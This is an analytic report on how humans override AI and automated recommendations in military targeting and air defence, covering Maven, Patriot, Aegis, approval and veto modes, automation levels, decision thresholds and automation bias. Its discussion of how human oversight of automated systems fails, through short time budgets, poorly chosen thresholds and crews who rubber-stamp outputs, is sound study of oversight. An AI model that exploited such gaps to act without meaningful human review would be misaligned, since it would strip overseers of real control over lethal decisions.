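# Human Override of AI Recommendations in Military Decisions: Design, Thresholds and Automation Bias

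## What an override is and where it can happen

Armed forces use software called decision-support systems to help people identify objects on radar, choose targets and predict an opponent's next move. These systems give a person an assessment or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. An override is a human decision that departs from what a system recommends or is about to do. For example, an analyst overrides a system by deleting a wrong label, and a missile crew does so by halting an automatic launch.

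Military leaders cite the human power to override AI recommendations when they explain why they can use decision-support software safely. In March 2026, during the US air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision-support systems, opens with this quotation. Cooper was describing who decides last, not whether that person can recognise a wrong recommendation. That ability depends a good deal on what software and other people have already decided.

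Militaries have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. Early systems relied on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). An output from a newer system is harder to check because nobody wrote down the rule behind it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a decision-support system may describe (flag a vehicle), forecast (predict a troop movement), recommend (nominate a target), or do all three.

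The main current example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It takes in drone video, satellite images, radar signals, electronic communications and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven produces labelled objects on a map, target lists ranked by importance, and ranked options for striking each target. Officers decide whether to strike and "supposedly review every target", as Klare (2026) warily puts it in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. More than 100,000 people used Maven by September 2026, about twice as many as in January, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands,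 as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. In a system like Maven, the recommendation to attack the truck passes through several people, and each can stop or change it.

People make some of the choices before the drone takes off, including which sensors feed the system, which databases it draws on and what kinds of object count as targets. An error at this stage affects everyone who relies on the system later, as out-of-date maps apparently did before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Someone can correct a record or withdraw a source. Users can also get the software changed, which alters every later recommendation rather than the single one that an override alters. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers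 of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that shifting weather had degraded an algorithm's performance and worked with the developers to improve it.

A computer-vision model then compares the picture of the truck with patterns it has learned and gives the label "launcher" a score, say 0.83 out of 1. This does not necessarily mean that 83 of 100 such trucks are launchers. Whether anyone sees the label depends on the threshold, which is the score at which a system recommends, acts, or sends a case to a person. The truck appears on the screen as a possible launcher if the threshold is 0.8, but as an ordinary truck if it is 0.9. Whoever set the threshold therefore decided how this truck would be shown without having seen it.

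Israel's forces have used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants. According to early press reports, operators judged each name in seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision was where to set the threshold, which operators then applied.

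Maven labels an object in the video, such as a truck, by showing the analyst a yellow box around it. The analyst can confirm, correct or delete the label, and this is the first time a person judges that particular truck. Staff then assess whether the truck is a lawful target and how much it matters compared with the others on the target list. They can remove it from the list or move it down.

The software also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the truck, using time to strike, distance and fuel. A planner who chooses the third option over the first has overridden the recommendation about how to attack, but not the judgment that the truck is a launcher.

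The request then goes up the chain of command. A commander can approve it, refuse it, postpone it or ask for another look. By now an analyst has confirmed the target, a staff has filtered it and a planner has matched it to a weapon. Each of them may have caught an error. But an error they all missed now looks better founded than it did as a yellow box, and the commander is further from the video than the analyst was.

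After the order, a pilot or gun crew may still hold fire, and some weapons accept a command to abort. Damage reports go back into the system, which, according to Klare, can turn them into new target lists within minutes. Someone who corrects a false damage report can prevent a needless second attack on the truck.

An armed force does not have to keep all these stops. After conversations with Palantir's representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that users can automate parts of the platform to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A person still makes a decision in such an arrangement, and Cooper's sentence would still be true of it, but it could leave out the analyst and the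 staff officer who might have caught the mistake earlier.

### Recommending a target and engaging one

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, so its user cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike or when. The definition includes weapons without AI, such as landmines.

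The difference matters when the system makes a mistake. If an autonomous weapon takes a civilian car for a military vehicle, it attacks the car unless something intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person accepts the label and acts on it. People can override both kinds of system. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can step in. The crews of close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles can cancel or suspend an attack.

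The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is, on paper, a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another, with the same radar and missiles in both. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes these modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot identifies and ranks threats but does not fire until a person orders the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires on whatever meets the set parameters unless a person halts it. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that a system's category depends on how a force configures and commands it.

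When a crew has only seconds to decide, even the system's mode is a poor guide to how much human judgment goes into a launch. The Army warned in 2002 guidance that once the Patriot has classified a track as a ballistic missile, the time for engagement decisions is "very limited". The crew then has the system's classification and recommendation, but hardly any chance to look for other evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In some of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system".

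The Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic settings still differ when the crew adds no judgment. If the crew freezes, the system does not fire in the semi-automatic setting but does fire in the automatic one.

### Right and wrong overrides

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, use the names over-reliance for following wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. With an air-defence crew whose system recommends firing, the four outcomes look like this:

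| | Crew follows the advice | Crew rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision: it fires on an enemy missile | Under-reliance: it holds fire and the missile gets through |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: it fires on a friendly aircraft | Useful override: it holds fire and the aircraft survives |

Only the bottom right cell contains overrides that help. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of whether overrides help. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and two officers each reject ten, an override rate of 10 per cent. If one officer rejects exactly the ten wrong recommendations, no errors remain. If the other rejects ten right ones and follows the ten wrong ones, there are twenty errors, twice as many as if the officer had approved everything.

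An override can also lead a crew to fire, although the crew in the table holds fire whenever it rejects the advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Following the system would have meant holding fire. It is less clear whether the crew rejected the correct reading or never took it in, and only rejecting it would be an override in the strict sense.

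The table also does not record what the person would have decided alone, a limit that Raees and Papangelis discuss. Someone who follows correct advice may have weighed it well or may already have held the same opinion. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore used a procedure in which people give their own answer, see the advice and then choose whether to change it.

Automation bias means relying on a system more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice and belongs in the table's bottom left cell. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the system gave no alert. The table leaves out omission errors because it covers only cases where the system makes a recommendation. If the truck from the earlier example scores 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8, no yellow box appears, so there is nothing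 to reject and the override rate does not change. Aegis has a setting that automatically removes tracks from the operator's display when they match criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. If it removes a real aircraft by mistake, the operator has nothing on the display to override. Such a miss reflects automation bias only if the person had other evidence, or could have looked for it, and assumed from the lack of an alert that no action was needed.

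Algorithm aversion (the top right cell) is the opposite failing of rejecting a system's advice even though the system is more reliable than the alternative. One bad decision is poor evidence of either tendency, since a person who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will still make five errors. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin stress, a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms. Such a person may simply use the system for what it does well.

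### What a useful override requires

A person who is free to reject a recommendation may still have no good way of knowing when to do so. To make useful overrides, the person needs information, time, authority and skill. Information means evidence beyond the recommendation itself, such as the video around the yellow box or another sensor's view of the truck. The person needs time to examine that evidence and respond before the weapon acts. Authority is the power to stop or change the action, both in the software and in the chain of command. Skill includes telling a launcher from a fuel tanker and knowing when the software tends to fail, for instance in bad weather.

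These conditions are close to those that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out for AI systems in general in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is roughly authority, and they exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access includes information and much of skill. Time is not a separate condition, but it is partly covered by self-control, which for them includes being able to keep one's attention on the task.

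Information, time, authority and skill are necessary for a useful override but do not guarantee one, because they leave out fitting intentions. The overseer must also want to prevent the harm. An officer who has all four may still approve a list without checking it because superiors want it cleared by noon. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the conditions of Sterz and colleagues to interface design, suggests that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making oversight work more motivating.

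The four conditions can fail separately, and fixing one may not fix another. An extra minute is of little use to an analyst who can see only the label. Any case in which a person was supposed to catch a machine's mistake can be checked against all four. The Patriot crews of 2003 who were working in semi-automatic mode had the authority to intervene, because the system could not fire without them. They probably had little time. A review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found fault with the displays, which bears on whether the crews had the information they needed. Critics of the crews' training said that it drilled them in routines at the expense of judgment.

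## Approval, veto and abort: how the override is built in

A Patriot missile system has two modes, and it fires without crew action in only one of them. Engineers designed the modes, and officers choose which one to use. Their decisions also determine how long the crew has to respond, who can veto a launch and whether anyone can abort a missile in flight.

### Approval and veto

In approval mode, also called management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. In veto mode, or management by exception, it acts unless a person objects within a set time. Legal and policy writers usually describe the human as "in the loop" in approval mode and "on the loop" in veto mode. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator "who can override the robots' actions".

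The choice between approval and veto mode matters most when the operator doesn't answer, perhaps because they are busy with another track or the radio link has failed. Without an answer, the attack is held in approval mode and goes ahead in veto mode. The mode makes little difference when an attentive operator has only one track to watch, since a refusal stops the attack either way. Choosing a mode therefore means choosing whether to risk failing to attack when necessary or attacking by mistake when the operator can't respond. A ship under missile attack may sink if its defences wait for an answer, whereas an unanswered request to bomb a warehouse usually only causes a delay.

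A veto also needs a time limit, which can matter more than the choice of override mode. Ten minutes is enough to look at the drone video again, but a two-second limit is hardly different from letting the system act and telling people afterwards. Approval mode also has a deadline, although no designer sets it, because approval is useless once the incoming missile has arrived.

### Ten levels of automation

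Both modes come from a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely and ranked the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table follows a later version of the scale, which *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* (Cummings and Guerlain) applied to a missile.

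| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves (approval mode) |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts (veto mode) |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
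| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gives each stage its own level of automation. A single number for the whole job would not show which parts the computer has taken over. Separate levels are useful for describing Patriot, which, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), has one setting for identifying aircraft (automatic or manual) and another for engaging them (automatic or semi-automatic). If a crew identifies tracks manually and leaves the firing to the computer, it still makes the judgment on which the firing depends.

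The scale is hard to apply consistently even with this refinement. Cummings and Guerlain rate a computer that recommends the best three missiles as level 4 in one passage and a similar aid as level 2 in another. The scale also does not account for the length of the veto window, so windows of two seconds and ten minutes both count as level 6.

Other critics doubt that the levels predict much about behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real workplaces. If they are right, the levels usefully describe what a system permits, but a force cannot use them to predict how well its operators will catch errors.

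### An early test: redirecting a missile in flight

Cummings and Guerlain used the levels to decide how much a computer should help with a new task, redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. Its newest version, then still in design, would let a controller send a missile already in the air to a target that had just appeared. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike, too many for anyone to sort through by hand. Druce, Grebe and Brewer (2018) record in *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* that this version reached the US fleet in 2004 with communications that worked in flight.

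Cummings and Guerlain had the computer check which missiles have enough fuel and the right warhead, because that step just applies rules. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles is different, because the controller may have information that the program lacks, such as an intelligence agency's warning that another target will soon appear nearby.

To see whether a recommendation would help with this choice, they tested 64 engineering students who had passed a quiz after about 90 minutes of training. Working on paper, each student received a table of missiles and targets, which included the time left to redirect each missile, and circled the missile they would send to the new target. Each did this twice, once with the plain table and once with shaded circles that ranked three candidates. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because their instructions included intelligence that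 the algorithm could not consider.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < .001), but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .222). They were wrong more often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = .024).

This suggests automation bias, but only weakly. Each student made only one decision with the ranking. Those who got the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder, and the paper does not report how students did on the same problem without a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain write that the test does not establish cause and effect, but they still left the ranking out of their next prototype, which would show all the suitable missiles and let the controller choose. Given the uncertain result, that seems reasonable for a new weapon with no experienced users, although it gave up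 the gain in speed.

The experiment bears on whether people should see the data behind an answer or only the answer. It did not compare approval with veto, because the students made the choice themselves in both versions. A controller who sees only "send missile 3" has little basis for accepting or refusing it, but one with the full table can notice that the ranking ignores the intelligence report. Cummings describes a dual-screen simulator for the same job that shows the controller every missile on a map, with a bar showing its time of impact and remaining fuel.

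Cummings and Mitchell later tested single operators who supervised several drones with increasing levels of automated help. At low workload, the operators' strategies changed little from one level to the next. But when they received explicit recommendations and could also negotiate later arrival times at targets, they became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. More ways to change a plan can evidently take up attention that operators need to carry it out.

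### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Air-defence systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have had both approval and veto modes for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles just before they would hit a ship. Aegis controls longer-range missiles fired from warships, and Patriot does much the same on land.

| System and setting | What the machine does | What the operator can do | If nobody acts |
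|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Ranks threats in a queue | Engage each target by hand | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires at targets from the queue | Halt an engagement, or engage a target by hand | Launch |
| Aegis, "Auto SM" | Identifies threats and alerts the crew | Engage by hand | No launch |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Halt an engagement | Launch |
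| Phalanx, manual | Finds and tracks a threat | Order the gun to fire | No firing |
| Phalanx, automatic | Finds, tracks and fires at a threat | Hold fire | Firing |

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot's settings with Aegis's doctrines, which are rules that the crew switches on in the computer. Separate doctrines handle identification. Several sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode, so they can correct the track's label as well as stop the launch.

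Patriot's automatic mode gives its crew fewer points at which to step in. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" where an operator can influence how the system chooses its targets. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system. Safeguard was built for nuclear war at the edge of space, where a defender would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it may share with friendly aircraft.

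When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was to keep automatic mode, in which operators can veto an engagement but don't have to approve it, for emergencies. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic engagements. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues note, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance. Bode (2021) sees a wider pattern of this kind in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which summarises a study with Tom Watts of 28 air-defence systems. In Bode's view, decades of use have gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force.

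### Whose refusal counts

The person at the console may not have the authority to fire. After Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defence. Each launch then needed specific permission from an Air Force controller. A controller who sees the wider air picture may well catch a mistake that the crew cannot. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for the crew to request permission, and thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

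A force can also divide the work between two people at the same level. According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, one operator in a Patriot control shelter starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. The Army's handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a similar division higher up, where brigade and battalion staff discuss identification on one voice circuit and engagement on another.

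A rule that two people must agree can make a system more or less cautious, depending on what they must agree to. Suppose that each of two operators fails to object to launches against 10 per cent of friendly aircraft, wrongly objects to launches against 5 per cent of enemy missiles, and errs independently of the other. If both must agree to a launch, the battery fires at 1 per cent of the friendly aircraft and lets nearly 10 per cent of the missiles through. If both must agree to stop a launch, it fires at 19 per cent of the friendly aircraft and lets only 0.25 per cent of the missiles through. Real operators see much the same radar picture and will often make the same mistake, so a second person adds less protection than these figures suggest. Separate duties and voice circuits may help if they give the operators different information.

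### Stopping a weapon after launch

Some weapons let a person change the decision after release. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. A much cruder method is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which the 1987 manual warns will destroy all of the battery's missiles in the air. This also stops the battery from searching for or tracking anything else, a serious drawback during an attack.

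Crews sometimes improvise their own safeguards. After the first of the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. This resembled approval mode, but returning a launcher to "ready" let it fire at once if the computer already had a target. Hawley recounts that a tactical director gave that order intending only to prepare, and the battery shot down a US Navy jet. Any control that can release a weapon should be clearly labelled as doing so.

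### A time budget

A simple calculation shows how much these choices depend on time. Suppose that a radar first sees a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. If the system needs 15 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the missile, about 32 seconds remain for a decision. If four missiles arrive together and one person checks them in turn, that is 8 seconds each:

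(distance ÷ speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time) ÷ number of tracks

Suppose that a proper check takes 12 seconds, that the operator's checks are always right, and that one of the four tracks is really a friendly aircraft. The operator has time for two checks before the last moment for launch. In approval mode, the friendly aircraft is safe because the battery fires only at tracks the operator has checked and approved. But at least one of the three enemy missiles gets through, and two do if the operator spent one of the checks on the aircraft. In veto mode, the battery fires at all three missiles. It also fires at the friendly aircraft unless the operator happened to check it, and the chance of that is 50% if the order of checks is random.

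An abort control changes this result because the operator can keep checking during the interceptors' 20 seconds of flight. That gives the operator 52 seconds in all, and four checks take 48. In veto mode, the operator could therefore check every track before impact, with 4 seconds left for the abort command to take effect. A crew in approval mode could do the same by approving all four launches at once and checking afterwards, but it would then be using approval mode as a veto. In either mode, the crew may waste an interceptor on an aircraft that turns out not to be a target.

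Other steps quickly use up the time. Asking a higher headquarters for permission might take 10 seconds, which leaves 22 for a single missile. Reserving time for a second interceptor in case the first misses takes another 20 and leaves 2. A missile flying at 600 metres per second arrives in 33 seconds, but tracking and interception take 35, so this battery could not stop it even without a human check. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres has only 5 seconds to engage the original missile, so the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses whether to switch the gun to automatic and where it may fire.

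Some writers conclude that people should not judge individual targets at such speeds. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, cites ship self-defence as a case where a person in the loop can make the result worse. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as engagements that drift from the expected pattern, and intervene when they see them. His argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, as with four similar tracks and 8 seconds for each. It is weaker if the operator has information the software lacks, such as a radio call just heard from a friendly pilot.

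### Stopping an attack and starting one

A one-way veto lets a person stop an attack but not start one that the system has not recommended, for example because it missed the target. A two-way override lets the person do both. Patriot's automatic mode is two-way, since the 1987 manual allows operators to engage targets by hand while the computer runs its own engagements.

The two arrangements correct different errors. A one-way veto can prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled hostile, but it cannot help when the system labels an enemy missile as harmless. Missing that missile could be fatal for a ship or an air base, which is a good reason to let air-defence crews fire on their own judgment. But crews with that power can also fire wrongly when the system is right. Aegis had correctly identified the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, so a crew with only a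 one-way veto would probably have had no launch to approve. A one-way veto is easier to defend where waiting does little harm, as with many planned strikes, and more so if people's reasons for adding targets are worse than their reasons for removing them.

Starting an attack also calls for better evidence than stopping one. An unclear picture is a reasonable ground for an officer to refuse a strike, but not to order one.

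A one-way veto lets a crew halt automatic launches but not order them, yet the crew may still be able to start an attack by editing data. If the computer fires at tracks labelled "hostile" and the crew can change a label from "unknown" to "hostile", then changing the label starts an attack. Removing the crew's ability to edit labels would prevent this, but it would also stop them from correcting the label on a friendly aircraft that the computer has marked as hostile. A designer could instead let one person change a label to "friend" and require a second person to confirm any change to "hostile".

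## Choosing a fixed threshold

Somebody has to choose the score that an object, such as the truck that scored 0.83, must reach before the system shows it to an analyst as a possible launcher. If this threshold is fixed, it stays the same until somebody resets it, rather than changing with workload or risk. The usual method for choosing it starts by comparing the harm of a wrong strike with the harm of a missed target. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities and people can agree on how the two harms compare.

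### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose the truck is a launcher with probability p. A strike is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, and holding fire is a mistake with probability p. If a wrong strike costs C_FA (FA for false alarm) and a missed target costs C_M, the expected costs are:

- strike: (1 − p) × C_FA
- hold fire: p × C_M

Striking costs no more than holding fire when (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_M, which rearranges to

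p ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, and nobody should strike a truck that scores 0.83. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A ship's crew that thinks missing a missile is nine times as bad as firing at a false track would use 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so whoever sets the threshold has to compare a life with a military gain, but doesn't have to assign a life an absolute value.

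Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply the rule to donated kidneys, which US organ agencies offer to patients in order of priority. Some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. A model estimates the probability that a patient will accept a kidney within 100 offers, and the agency keeps to the list if that probability is high enough. The paper treats risking the loss of a kidney as twice as bad as skipping the queue needlessly, so the threshold is two thirds.

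The rule also gives different thresholds for an alert and for a strike. If a yellow box only prompts an analyst to look at the video, a false box wastes a minute of work, so the threshold for showing it can be far lower than 0.9. But a force that sets a low alert threshold for this reason is already relying on the analyst to catch and override the false boxes.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

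With a lower threshold, a system finds more targets but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic curve shows this trade-off. It plots the share of real targets that the system flags against the share of other objects that it flags, at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left of the graph, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing, to the top right, where the threshold is zero and the system flags everything. A good system's curve bends towards the top left corner, where the system would find every target without a false alarm.

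Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve. A force needs a better model or better data to get a better curve. Pollack and colleagues found such a difference between their strongest model and a standard clinical index at the same cost ratio. The model flagged 67% of the usable kidneys that were hard to place and wrongly flagged 14% of the others, while the index flagged about 57% and 22%.

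The curve leaves out the base rate, the share of all cases that really are targets. Suppose a drone survey covers 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, and the force can choose between a sensitive setting and a strict one:

| | Sensitive (90% detection, 5% false alarms) | Strict (70% detection, 0.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Other objects flagged | 495 | about 50 |
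| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 59% |
| Targets missed | 10 | 30 |
| Review time at one minute per flag | 9 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours |

There are 99 other objects for every target, so even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, an analyst using the sensitive setting should override 85% of the flags, which takes a long day's work. The strict setting makes the job much lighter but leaves 30 targets unflagged, and only someone who looks through the unflagged video could find them.

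Whether either setting is usable depends on the analyst's skill. If a missed target counts as 1 penalty point and a wrong strike as 9, striking nothing totals 100 points, because all 100 targets escape. Striking every flag is far worse, at about 4,465 points with the sensitive setting and 476 with the strict one. With an analyst who rejects 90% of the false flags and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones, the strict setting leads to 63 correct strikes and 5 wrong ones. That totals 82 points, which is better than striking nothing. With the same analyst, the sensitive setting leads to 81 correct strikes and about 50 wrong ones, for a total of 465 points. To reduce that to 100 without losing any of the 81 correct strikes, the analyst would have to reject 98% of the false flags.

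So a setting that shows the analyst more is not automatically the cautious choice, though it can be the right one if misses are the greater danger. If the weights on misses and false alarms are reversed, the sensitive setting has the lower weighted total with the same analyst, at 221 against 338.

### Two cut-offs

A single threshold of, say, 0.9 treats a truck that scores 0.91 like one that scores 0.99. A common alternative uses two thresholds. The system accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and refers the rest to a person, which is a form of deferral. In a decision-support system, "accept" would normally mean recommending the target, not striking it.

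*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows how to set thresholds when reviewers can check only a limited number of cases. The US Air Force's research laboratory funded the work, though the paper's examples are civilian. If the system assigns probability p to one of two answers and must decide alone, it picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes that risk, so review is most useful at p = 0.5, and reviewers should get the cases closest to 0.5.

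Muric and Minton tested 900 pairs of cut-offs on simulated sets of 10,000 cases. They scored each pair with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets found. When the simulated scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, the highest F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93, and further reviews raised F1 by less and less.

Centring the reviews on 0.5 makes sense only if both errors are equally bad, and Muric and Minton leave the unequal case to future work. To extend their approach, let p be the probability that an object is a military target, C_M the loss from a miss and C_FA the loss from a false alarm. Without a review, the system takes the action with the lower expected loss, which is p × C_M for rejecting the object and (1 − p) × C_FA for accepting it. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, this lower loss peaks at p = 0.9.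 If C_M is 1 and a review adds a loss of 0.09, a perfect reviewer should see every object with p between 0.09 and 0.99. A force that copied a band of 0.3 to 0.7 from an application where both errors are equally bad would let the system accept an object with a 25% chance of being civilian.

A case may also need a person because the system has data on too few similar cases. Pollack and colleagues let their model act only if the whole 99% confidence interval around its estimate lies on one side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and 19 of 20 earlier trucks that looked like this one were launchers. The estimate is 0.95, but by their formula the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99, so the case goes to a person. With 1,900 out of 2,000, the interval is 0.94 to 0.96 and the system can act. In their test, the model settled 93.5% of kidneys this way and deferred the rest to a more complex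 model, not to doctors.

### Measuring the people first

Real reviewers make mistakes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring how well reviewers perform before setting the cut-offs. The January 2026 version of the paper sets out the method and tests it on fact-checking.

In one method, researchers tell people the AI's probability x that a statement is true and measure V(x), how often people then classify the statement correctly. Someone who follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide when V(x) is higher than that, and the AI should decide when it is lower. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other cases the system sends them.

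In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with bonuses for accuracy. They could search the web, and they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73.3% of the time. But when the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow the AI.

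People therefore gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI predicted with certainty that it was true than when its prediction was 0.5. So they checked less when the AI was confident, but still rejected too many of its correct predictions.

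The second stage compared five policies, with 40 statements for each new participant. Leaving everything to the AI is included for comparison:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three levels (like a traffic light) | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, without its prediction | 74.7% |
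| AI when confident; people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy let the AI decide when its probability fell outside the range from 0.33 to 0.69 and left the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases made no significant difference. Results were 2.6 percentage points worse when a person had to decide every case. The method predicted most of these results closely, but people without AI help did somewhat better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people.

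A force should not copy the study's cut-offs, because the participants were amateurs judging harmless statements, both kinds of error counted equally, and nobody was trying to deceive the AI. The method is more useful, provided that a force tests its own analysts and counts wrong strikes and misses separately. A force that requires a human decision in every case gives up the policies that did best in the study and has to rely on people who look less carefully when they see a confident score.

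A better model changes how much work should go to people. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's predictions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over leaving everything to the AI fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. They ran no new trial with people and assumed that V(x) stays the same with a different AI.

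### When a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

All of these calculations assume that the system's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the objects that score 0.9 are targets. Suppose that only 70% are. If striking a non-target is nine times as bad as missing a target, the expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from striking and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from holding fire. A threshold of 0.9 would be correct for that ratio if the scores were calibrated, but here it leads the system to recommend the action with almost four times the expected loss.

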